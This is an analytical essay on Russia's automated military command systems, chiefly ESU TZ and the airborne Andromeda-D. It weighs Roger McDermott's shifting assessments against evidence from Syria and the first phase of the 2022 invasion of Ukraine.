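McDermott gives prices for two different things. The 2013 figure, about 10 billion rubles ($320 million at the time), is for equipping the education centre's branches. In the 2020 study, he puts the cost of equipping one brigade at 8 billion rubles ($123 million) and says industry can equip three brigades a year. At that price, 10 billion rubles would not pay for eleven complete brigade sets, so the branches must have been due to receive something much smaller.

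Vasiliy Borisov, then first deputy director of Sozvezdiye, gave the brigade figure at the time of Putin's visit in January 2010. McDermott quoted it in August 2011, when it was worth $273 million. Its dollar value has since fallen to $123 million because the ruble weakened. The figure is a manufacturer's estimate from before the main trials, so it is a poor guide to what the army paid ten years later.

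Nezavisimaya Gazeta calculated that equipping 85 brigades at 8 billion rubles each would cost 680 billion rubles, or about a trillion with higher headquarters included, which was roughly a year of Russian defence orders. At three brigades a year, the work would take 28 years. Limiting the programme to the 39 combined-arms brigades that the army planned in 2008 would cut this to 13 years and 312 billion rubles. The first brigade's computers would need replacing by the time the last brigade was equipped.

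### A separate system for the paratroopers

The Airborne Forces adopted their own system, Andromeda-D, rather than wait for ESU TZ. In August 2011 their chief of staff, Lieutenant General Nikolay Ignatov, said that Andromeda-D had passed its troop trials and was already in place in the 76th Air Assault Division. The state had ordered it for two more divisions and a brigade. Andromeda-D covers the division down to the individual soldier, with fixed command posts for commanders as far down as battalion and vehicle-mounted equipment for tactical units. Ignatov also said that it would absorb Polet-K, an earlier airborne system that was only about a third of the way into service in 2010. In early 2013 the airborne commander, Vladimir Shamanov, promised to complete the changeover that year, though McDermott thought it might take until 2015.

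Ignatov said the system was developed by NIISSU, a research institute for communications and control systems. A 2016 report by the news agency TASS, which Army Recognition published as *Future Russian armored vehicles will be equipped with Andromeda-D command and control*, credits Sozvezdiye instead. NIISSU may have designed the system and Sozvezdiye built it, but neither Ignatov nor TASS mentions a second company. Ignatov is the better source on this because he was speaking for the customer while the system was entering service.

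Andromeda-D works much like ESU TZ. According to TASS, its laptops exchange data by radio, radio relay and satellite, and satellite navigation usually plots each laptop's position on the map automatically. McDermott and Bartles suggest that Andromeda-D was probably a model for the army's system.

The dates support only part of that suggestion. Andromeda-D reached the troops first, but work on ESU TZ had begun in 2000 and testing in 2006, while the paratroopers were still trying out Polet-K in the winter of 2010. Andromeda-D can therefore hardly have shaped the original design of ESU TZ, though it may have influenced the repairs after 2012. In 2016 Sozvezdiye's parent company said it was using the experience from Andromeda-D in more advanced command systems, but it did not name ESU TZ.

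Having two systems was awkward. Viktor Murakhovskiy, a Russian defence editor, pointed out that paratroopers sometimes fight beside motorised infantry and tanks. Commanders then need full information from one another whether they use Andromeda-D or ESU TZ. If the systems cannot exchange data, a tank commander may not see the paratroopers on his map, and somebody has to pass their position by voice and enter it by hand.

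The ministry responded in 2016 with a plan to make Andromeda-D compatible with the army's planned new armoured vehicles, including the Armata, mostly by changing software. Airborne officers would be able to give orders to army crews and see their vehicles' speed, fuel and ammunition, and army officers could do the same with airborne vehicles. The first phase was due by the end of 2017. But older airborne vehicles lack the sensors to report their own condition, so they would send little more than their position, speed, direction and any data the crew had entered beforehand. One of these older types, the BMD-2, made up 80 per cent of the airborne forces' combat vehicles in 2010.

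### Dozens of systems and no common standard

Andromeda-D was one of many separate systems. The Aerospace Forces, the naval infantry, and the army's artillery and air defence troops also had their own. The analyst Aleksandr Khramchikhin called it "fundamentally inadvisable" to design a command system for a single branch, because network-centric war needs systems that work together across all the forces, though he said Sozvezdiye's product was perhaps better than nothing. Kandaurov added that mismatched subsystems would cause misunderstandings between units and lengthen the command cycle, which automation was supposed to shorten.

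McDermott found deeper explanations in Russian military journals. Writing in Voyennaya Mysl in 2012, Colonels Vladimir Orlyanskiy and Pavel Dulnev and Lieutenant Colonel Aleksei Kostenko observed that the institutes and companies developing automated command did not coordinate their work. They wrote that nobody was surprised any more to find dozens of incompatible systems on the same battlefield. They also complained that the underlying mathematics was 30 or 40 years old, that its creators could no longer improve it, and that successors were "in no hurry to appear". Russian planning depends heavily on calculation, so these problems affect planning as well as the exchange of data.

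Major General I. A. Fedotov, a researcher at the General Staff Academy, told a conference in January 2016 that the command structure still consisted of separate vertical chains for the combined-arms formations, the combat branches and the supporting services. The forces had inherited this structure from a time when the air force and navy mainly supported a ground operation, so their commanders planned from their own headquarters. Joint operations now gave headquarters many more shared tasks, and Fedotov wanted to change the levels of command to suit. Software cannot make that change by itself. If air and ground commanders plan separately, automation helps each of them plan faster, but someone still has to reconcile their plans.

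In 2017, A. Ya. Oleynikov and I. I. Chusov wrote in the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences that Russia had no equivalent of the single document in which NATO sets out its standards for interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's information). Judging from open sources, nobody was writing one. State policy papers endorsed common standards without explaining how to achieve them. Oleynikov and Chusov warned that Russian forces might therefore lose command and control altogether in a network-centric war. Because they relied on open sources, they could have missed a classified standard, but the problems with Andromeda-D suggest that any such standard was ineffective.

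Oleynikov and Chusov pictured the armed forces' information space as a block with three dimensions: the branches of the forces, the levels of command, and functions such as reconnaissance, command and weapons. Each cell in the block has to work with every other. By a rough calculation, four branches, three levels and five functions make 60 cells and 1,770 possible pairs. Many of those pairs would never need to exchange data, but building a separate link for each pair that does would still be a huge task. With a common standard, each cell needs only one interface. But Oleynikov and Chusov expected an enemy to aim cyberattacks at these key interfaces, and they wanted security written into the standard from the start.

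McDermott and Bartles expected a new generation of systems to be sufficiently integrated between 2025 and 2030. Russia has since stopped prioritizing a single comprehensive command architecture, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS.

### The failure to work together

McDermott and Bartles trace the design flaws in ESU TZ to one cause, the failure of the senior generals, field commanders, defence ministry and industry to work together. The 2011 quarrel supports this explanation, since the designers were waiting for the army to decide how it wanted to fight while the army was waiting to see a product. By the time officers told the designers that the screens were unreadable, the programme was ten years old. Putin's complaint about the lack of a general designer also supports it, because nobody below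 Putin had the authority to settle such a dispute.

The diagnosis explains the delays and the cluttered maps better than it explains the incompatibility. If Sozvezdiye and the Ground Forces had worked together perfectly, they would probably have produced a good system for the Ground Forces, and sooner, but the Airborne Forces would still have had their own. Connecting the two systems required someone to impose a common standard, because each service was free to order what suited it. The Airborne Forces had little reason to ask for such a standard, since their system was in use while the Ground Forces' system was still failing its trials.

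## How far automation reached the tactical level

In early 2013, a few months after Kavkaz 2012, McDermott thought ESU TZ might be a second-best choice and was no panacea. By late 2018 he wrote that Russia had "tried and tested" its network in combat, and in November 2019 he ranked Russian automated command ahead of NATO's. His longer studies of 2020 and early 2021 were much more cautious. These judgements differ partly because he used different sources and partly because he did not always separate what Russia had announced from what its brigades had received.

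### Scouts and aircraft in Syria

According to McDermott's *Russia's Network-Centric Warfare Capability*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, whatever a satellite, drone or individual soldier saw in Syria went simultaneously to the NTsUO in Moscow. Soldiers used Strelets, the system for passing on target data, which came with the Ratnik-2 personal combat equipment. With it a scout could detect and identify a target, measure its coordinates and guide a strike to it. Strelets also handled communications and navigation, and exchanged data with radars, rangefinders and drones. McDermott concluded that such methods had spared Moscow from sending far more troops, and that Russian forces no longer relied on overwhelming numbers.

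Most of this detail comes from one article in Zvezda Weekly, which belongs to the defence ministry's media group. McDermott also cites Frants Klintsevich, a senior member of the upper house of Russia's parliament, who said in August 2017 that commandos were using Ratnik equipment to find targets for aircraft. Neither source gives figures for how long it took to strike a target after sighting it, or what share of strikes used the network.

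Even if the account is accurate, it reveals little about ESU TZ. McDermott lists ESU TZ among the systems that Russia had tested in Syria and at the Vostok 2018 exercise, but he does not name a unit that used it in Syria. McDermott and Bartles note that Russian sources sometimes treat Strelets as a component of ESU TZ and sometimes as a separate system. If it is a component, part of ESU TZ has been used in combat, but a scout guiding an aircraft to a target with Strelets does not show that a brigade commander can follow his companies on a digital map or send them orders through it. Russia officially called the campaign an aerospace operation, and its most advanced strikes came from aircraft and ships, whereas ESU TZ is for ground brigades.

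McDermott later gave a lower estimate of how much of Russia's campaign in Syria was networked. In his Jamestown Foundation paper of late 2020, he wrote that most Russian operations there had used unguided weapons and that networked experiments made up a small fraction of the total. He was still impressed that the Russians had used precision strikes in place of massed artillery fire, with drones checking the damage immediately afterwards. His source was a November 2016 article in Voyennaya Mysl, which is two years older than his enthusiastic report. Networked operations may have become more common between 2016 and 2018, but he repeated the lower estimate in his 2020 and 2021 studies without suggesting that they had.

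### A ranked list of plans within seconds

McDermott made his strongest claim in *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*, published by the Jamestown Foundation on 20 November 2019. The defence ministry had announced a "combat control information system", or ISBU, which it said used artificial intelligence and very large data sets to advise commanders. McDermott wrote that this put Russian decision-making and automated command "beyond the existing capabilities" of NATO forces. He thought Western planners would have to adjust to "a new reality" of faster Russian command.

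The ISBU is a software package for the wider ASU. It is supposed to collect data from every service on the commander's own troops, the enemy, roads, weather, ammunition, fuel and morale. Algorithms then work out possible plans, including how much force to send in each direction, how much ammunition to fire, where to hold reserves and how to evacuate the wounded. Within seconds the commander receives several options, with the most promising first. He can change their ranking by telling the software to prioritize speed, low losses or low use of supplies, and he makes the final decision.

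This is very close to the program that the blogger dragon_first_ru dismissed in 2012 as lacking reliable input data, and the 2019 announcement contained no answer to that objection. Viktor Murakhovskiy, the defence editor who explained the ISBU to the newspaper Izvestia, said that its accuracy depended on the source data and on "prescribed algorithms" that developers were still improving. That sounds more like a set of programmed formulas than software that has learned from records of real battles. He did say that artificial intelligence helped estimate the chances of taking a particular area, but he did not explain how or from what data.

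Automation could also save less time than "seconds" suggests. Russian norms allow 35 minutes for comparing options without automation, which is about a tenth of the six-hour target for a whole battle plan, if both figures describe the same process. The staff would still have to gather reports, plan supplies and issue orders, and that work depends on the rest of the command network.

The ministry said it had tested the ISBU in September 2019 at Tsentr 2019, an exercise with 128,000 personnel. The forces also tried out Akatsiya-M, Andromeda-D and ESU TZ there, and checked how well the systems resisted malware. McDermott does not report how many headquarters used the ISBU, how often commanders accepted its first choice, or whether its plans were better than those of an ordinary staff. He also gives no timings from a NATO headquarters. He inferred the Russian lead from his belief that Russian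 planning was already faster because it had fewer steps, and from the ministry's description of the new software.

He based that description mainly on one Izvestia report of 13 November. The report included comments from Murakhovskiy and Denis Kuskov, the head of a telecommunications analysis company, but neither gave trial results. RFE/RL's *Russian Military, Command Control Exceeds NATO Capacities* (2019) repeated McDermott's conclusion to a wider audience and attributed it to the Jamestown Foundation. It added no evidence, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

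### What the longer studies found

In October 2020, McDermott and Bartles wrote that only part of the Russian force had access to ASU technology. McDermott's Jamestown Foundation paper, published late that year, describes Russia's network-centric capability as "limited, embryonic and evolving". The forces had digitised all their fixed command posts but were still working on the mobile ones. This is a serious gap for a tactical system, because a brigade on the move has to command from vehicles.

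The expected date of full integration also slipped, from 2025–2030 in the October study to 2027–2030 in McDermott's later paper. He estimated that about 40 per cent of Ground Forces units might be on the network by 2030, along with all elite units, such as paratroopers and special forces. He based the 40 per cent on industry's capacity to deliver brigade sets. Ten years of production at three sets a year would equip 30 of the 85 brigades in Nezavisimaya Gazeta's costing, or 35 per cent. The estimate therefore assumes the factories would work at full capacity for a decade and the army would keep buying. McDermott also thought the ministry did not want to network the entire force.

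His Jamestown Foundation study of early 2021 calls the change in Russian decision-making a "revolution" and the army "exponentially more combat capable" than the one that entered Georgia in 2008. But it repeats that only part of the force had the equipment, and that problems of training and compatibility remained. Some of the improvement came from reformers cutting the number of stages an order passed through from 16 to five, which would save time even without computers.

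Most of these verdicts can be reconciled. An army may try out a network in a few operations while most of its brigades lack one. It may also have improved enormously since its orders travelled on paper without having overtaken other armies. On this reading, the 2018 article overstates a small experiment, and the "revolution" of 2021 is relative to the army of 2008.

McDermott's evidence does not support his 2019 claim that Russian command was already faster than NATO's. Russia's network was embryonic and most units were still waiting for their equipment, so it could not have had such a general lead. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Russia had a planning process that might produce orders sooner than NATO's if the software worked, the data were good and the brigades had the system.

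### The first days in Ukraine

The invasion of February 2022 was the first large ground war for the reformed army. In *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War*, McDermott and Bartles (2022) reconstruct its first five days, largely from Ukrainian official statements, local reports and social media. They found widespread chaos by the second day. Russian columns kept to the roads, bunched together and often ran far ahead of their supplies. Tanks and infantry moved separately, contrary to Russian doctrine, and the air force gave the ground troops little consistent support. Videos from the third day showed vehicles out of fuel, including an armoured carrier alone near Sumy with a tank 300 metres away waiting to refuel.

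ESU TZ is supposed to report fuel levels, among other things, up the chain of command. These crews may not have had the system, or may not have used it, or their headquarters may have known about the shortage and had no fuel to send. The videos don't show which explanation is right, and they are one-sided because Ukrainians had good reason to film abandoned Russian vehicles and post the footage.

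The paratroopers are a better test, because the 76th Air Assault Division had been equipped with Andromeda-D for a decade. On 25 February 2022 the division was reportedly heading for Kyiv through Belarus, and almost immediately there were reports that a Ukrainian brigade had stopped airborne units on the Bilous River in Chernihiv region. The next day 15 transport aircraft left Pskov, the division's base, and apparently turned back in the air. Andromeda-D gave the division's commanders no obvious advantage. But even an excellent digital map would not have protected transport aircraft from Ukrainian air defences, so these failures do not show that the system had broken down.

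### Political choice or military weakness

McDermott and Bartles blame Russia's failure in Ukraine on its top political and military leaders rather than its planners. Russian theory emphasises the "initial period of war", in which coordinated air and missile strikes, electronic warfare and cyberattacks destroy the enemy's air defences and command. McDermott and Bartles think the General Staff left this phase out of its plans because the Kremlin had ordered a "special military operation", which Russian theorists rank below war. They also argue that Putin's July 2021 essay on the nature of Ukraine made it hard for officers to propose plans that assumed a hostile population and a determined army. They believe Russia would probably have done far better with the full opening campaign, and they think its failure shows little about how it would fight NATO.

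McDermott's pre-war work lends this argument some support. In his Jamestown Foundation study of early 2021, he wrote that the General Staff associated battalion tactical groups (temporary formations built around a single battalion) with local conflicts and would use whole divisions and brigades in a large war. Russia then invaded with battalion tactical groups, as one would expect if its leaders did not think they were starting a large war.

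The rival explanation is that the military system was weak regardless of what politicians had ordered. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia’s Bungled Invasion* points to poor tactical communications in at least some Russian units, along with bad logistical planning and low morale. RUSI does not attribute the failure to these weaknesses alone, because it also finds that Russian forces departed from their earlier practice in ways that are hard to explain. Merkx (2023), in *Russia's War in Ukraine*, treats force structure and command and control as the two decisive factors, and regards both as products of the political regime. On this view, an army will tend to lack initiative if the regime distrusts it.

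By 2025 McDermott had moved some way towards this position. National Security Journal's *Russia's Military is 'Fundamentally Vulnerable'* quotes at length from his *Fractured Strategy*, a report for the Saratoga Foundation. He still starts from the Kremlin's "political fiction" of a limited operation and its belief that Ukraine would not resist, but he now also finds errors of "doctrine, force design, and systemic logic". He argues that rigid central command, fragile logistics and poor coordination between the services left Russian forces unable to adapt. These parts depended so closely on one another that the failure of one spread through the whole campaign.

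*Anatomy Of A Failed War* (Low, 2025) reposts a Kyiv Post article in which McDermott extends the argument beyond the first months. He told the newspaper that Russia had adapted "materially" but not "conceptually". Its war machine had become tougher and more industrial, but Moscow still controlled it from the centre. He described Ukraine as "flexible, networked". Its junior officers could make quick decisions themselves, and civilians reported Russian movements, many of them through messaging apps. He thought this advantage would last only if Ukraine had enough ammunition and electricity and kept up in drones and electronic warfare.

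The two articles in effect revise McDermott's earlier view. In 2020 he and Bartles had credited rigidity with making Russian command fast, but he now gave it as a reason for failure, and the army he called networked was Ukraine's. Neither article mentions ESU TZ, the ISBU or his 2019 claim, so readers have to infer the change in his view of automation.

The political explanation works best for the opening weeks. The Kremlin's expectations can explain the missing air campaign, the undermanned battalions and the supplies sufficient only for a short march, but not easily a style of command that, by McDermott's description, had not changed after three years of war and a mobilised economy.

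The Kremlin already exercised political control over the army before 2022. In 2021 McDermott called the Russian system "top heavy" and expected Putin to take a direct part in running a war. As evidence he quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, who said that during the Syrian campaign he reported to the defence minister every morning and evening, and that Putin identified the targets and set the objectives. The National Defence Management Centre (NTsUO) made such supervision easier, but an army designed to carry out Moscow's decisions quickly will do so even when those decisions are bad.

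The invasion is consistent with McDermott's cautious studies, which warned that the network was incomplete and that Russian commanders might struggle without full information. It is strong evidence against the 2019 verdict that Russian command was faster than NATO's. If that verdict had been right, at least some units should have shown it during the following weeks and months.

### Separate tools in place of one system

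The CSIS study found that Russia has since turned from a single comprehensive system to software for specific tactical tasks. Svod is meant to give commanders a common picture of the battlefield. Glaz/Groza links drone crews with artillery, and Planshet-A is a fire-control tool for gunners.

Each of these programs does much less than ESU TZ was meant to, which makes it easier to introduce. An artillery battery can start using a fire-control program without waiting for the brigade's supply officers to join the same network. If the program is poor, the army can replace it without redesigning everything else. They are also closer to the modest aids that dragon_first_ru had asked for. But without a common data format, they bring back the compatibility problem that Oleynikov and Chusov described in 2017.

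Software also needs a connection, and Russian front-line troops came to depend partly on Starlink, an American satellite internet service. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026* (2026) reports that Russian front-line units lost access to Starlink in February 2026, and counts this among the reasons for Ukraine's relative success in asymmetrical warfare in the first half of the year. This suggests that the Russian army's own radios and satellites could not replace Starlink, which fits the shortage of satellite capacity that McDermott and Bartles had inferred in 2020.

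There is no reliable public count of the brigades that received ESU TZ or of those that still use it. The change of approach makes McDermott's forecast of 40 per cent by 2030 look unlikely, at least for a network based on ESU TZ. But the army has not necessarily withdrawn the sets it already had, and some headquarters may be using them alongside the newer software.
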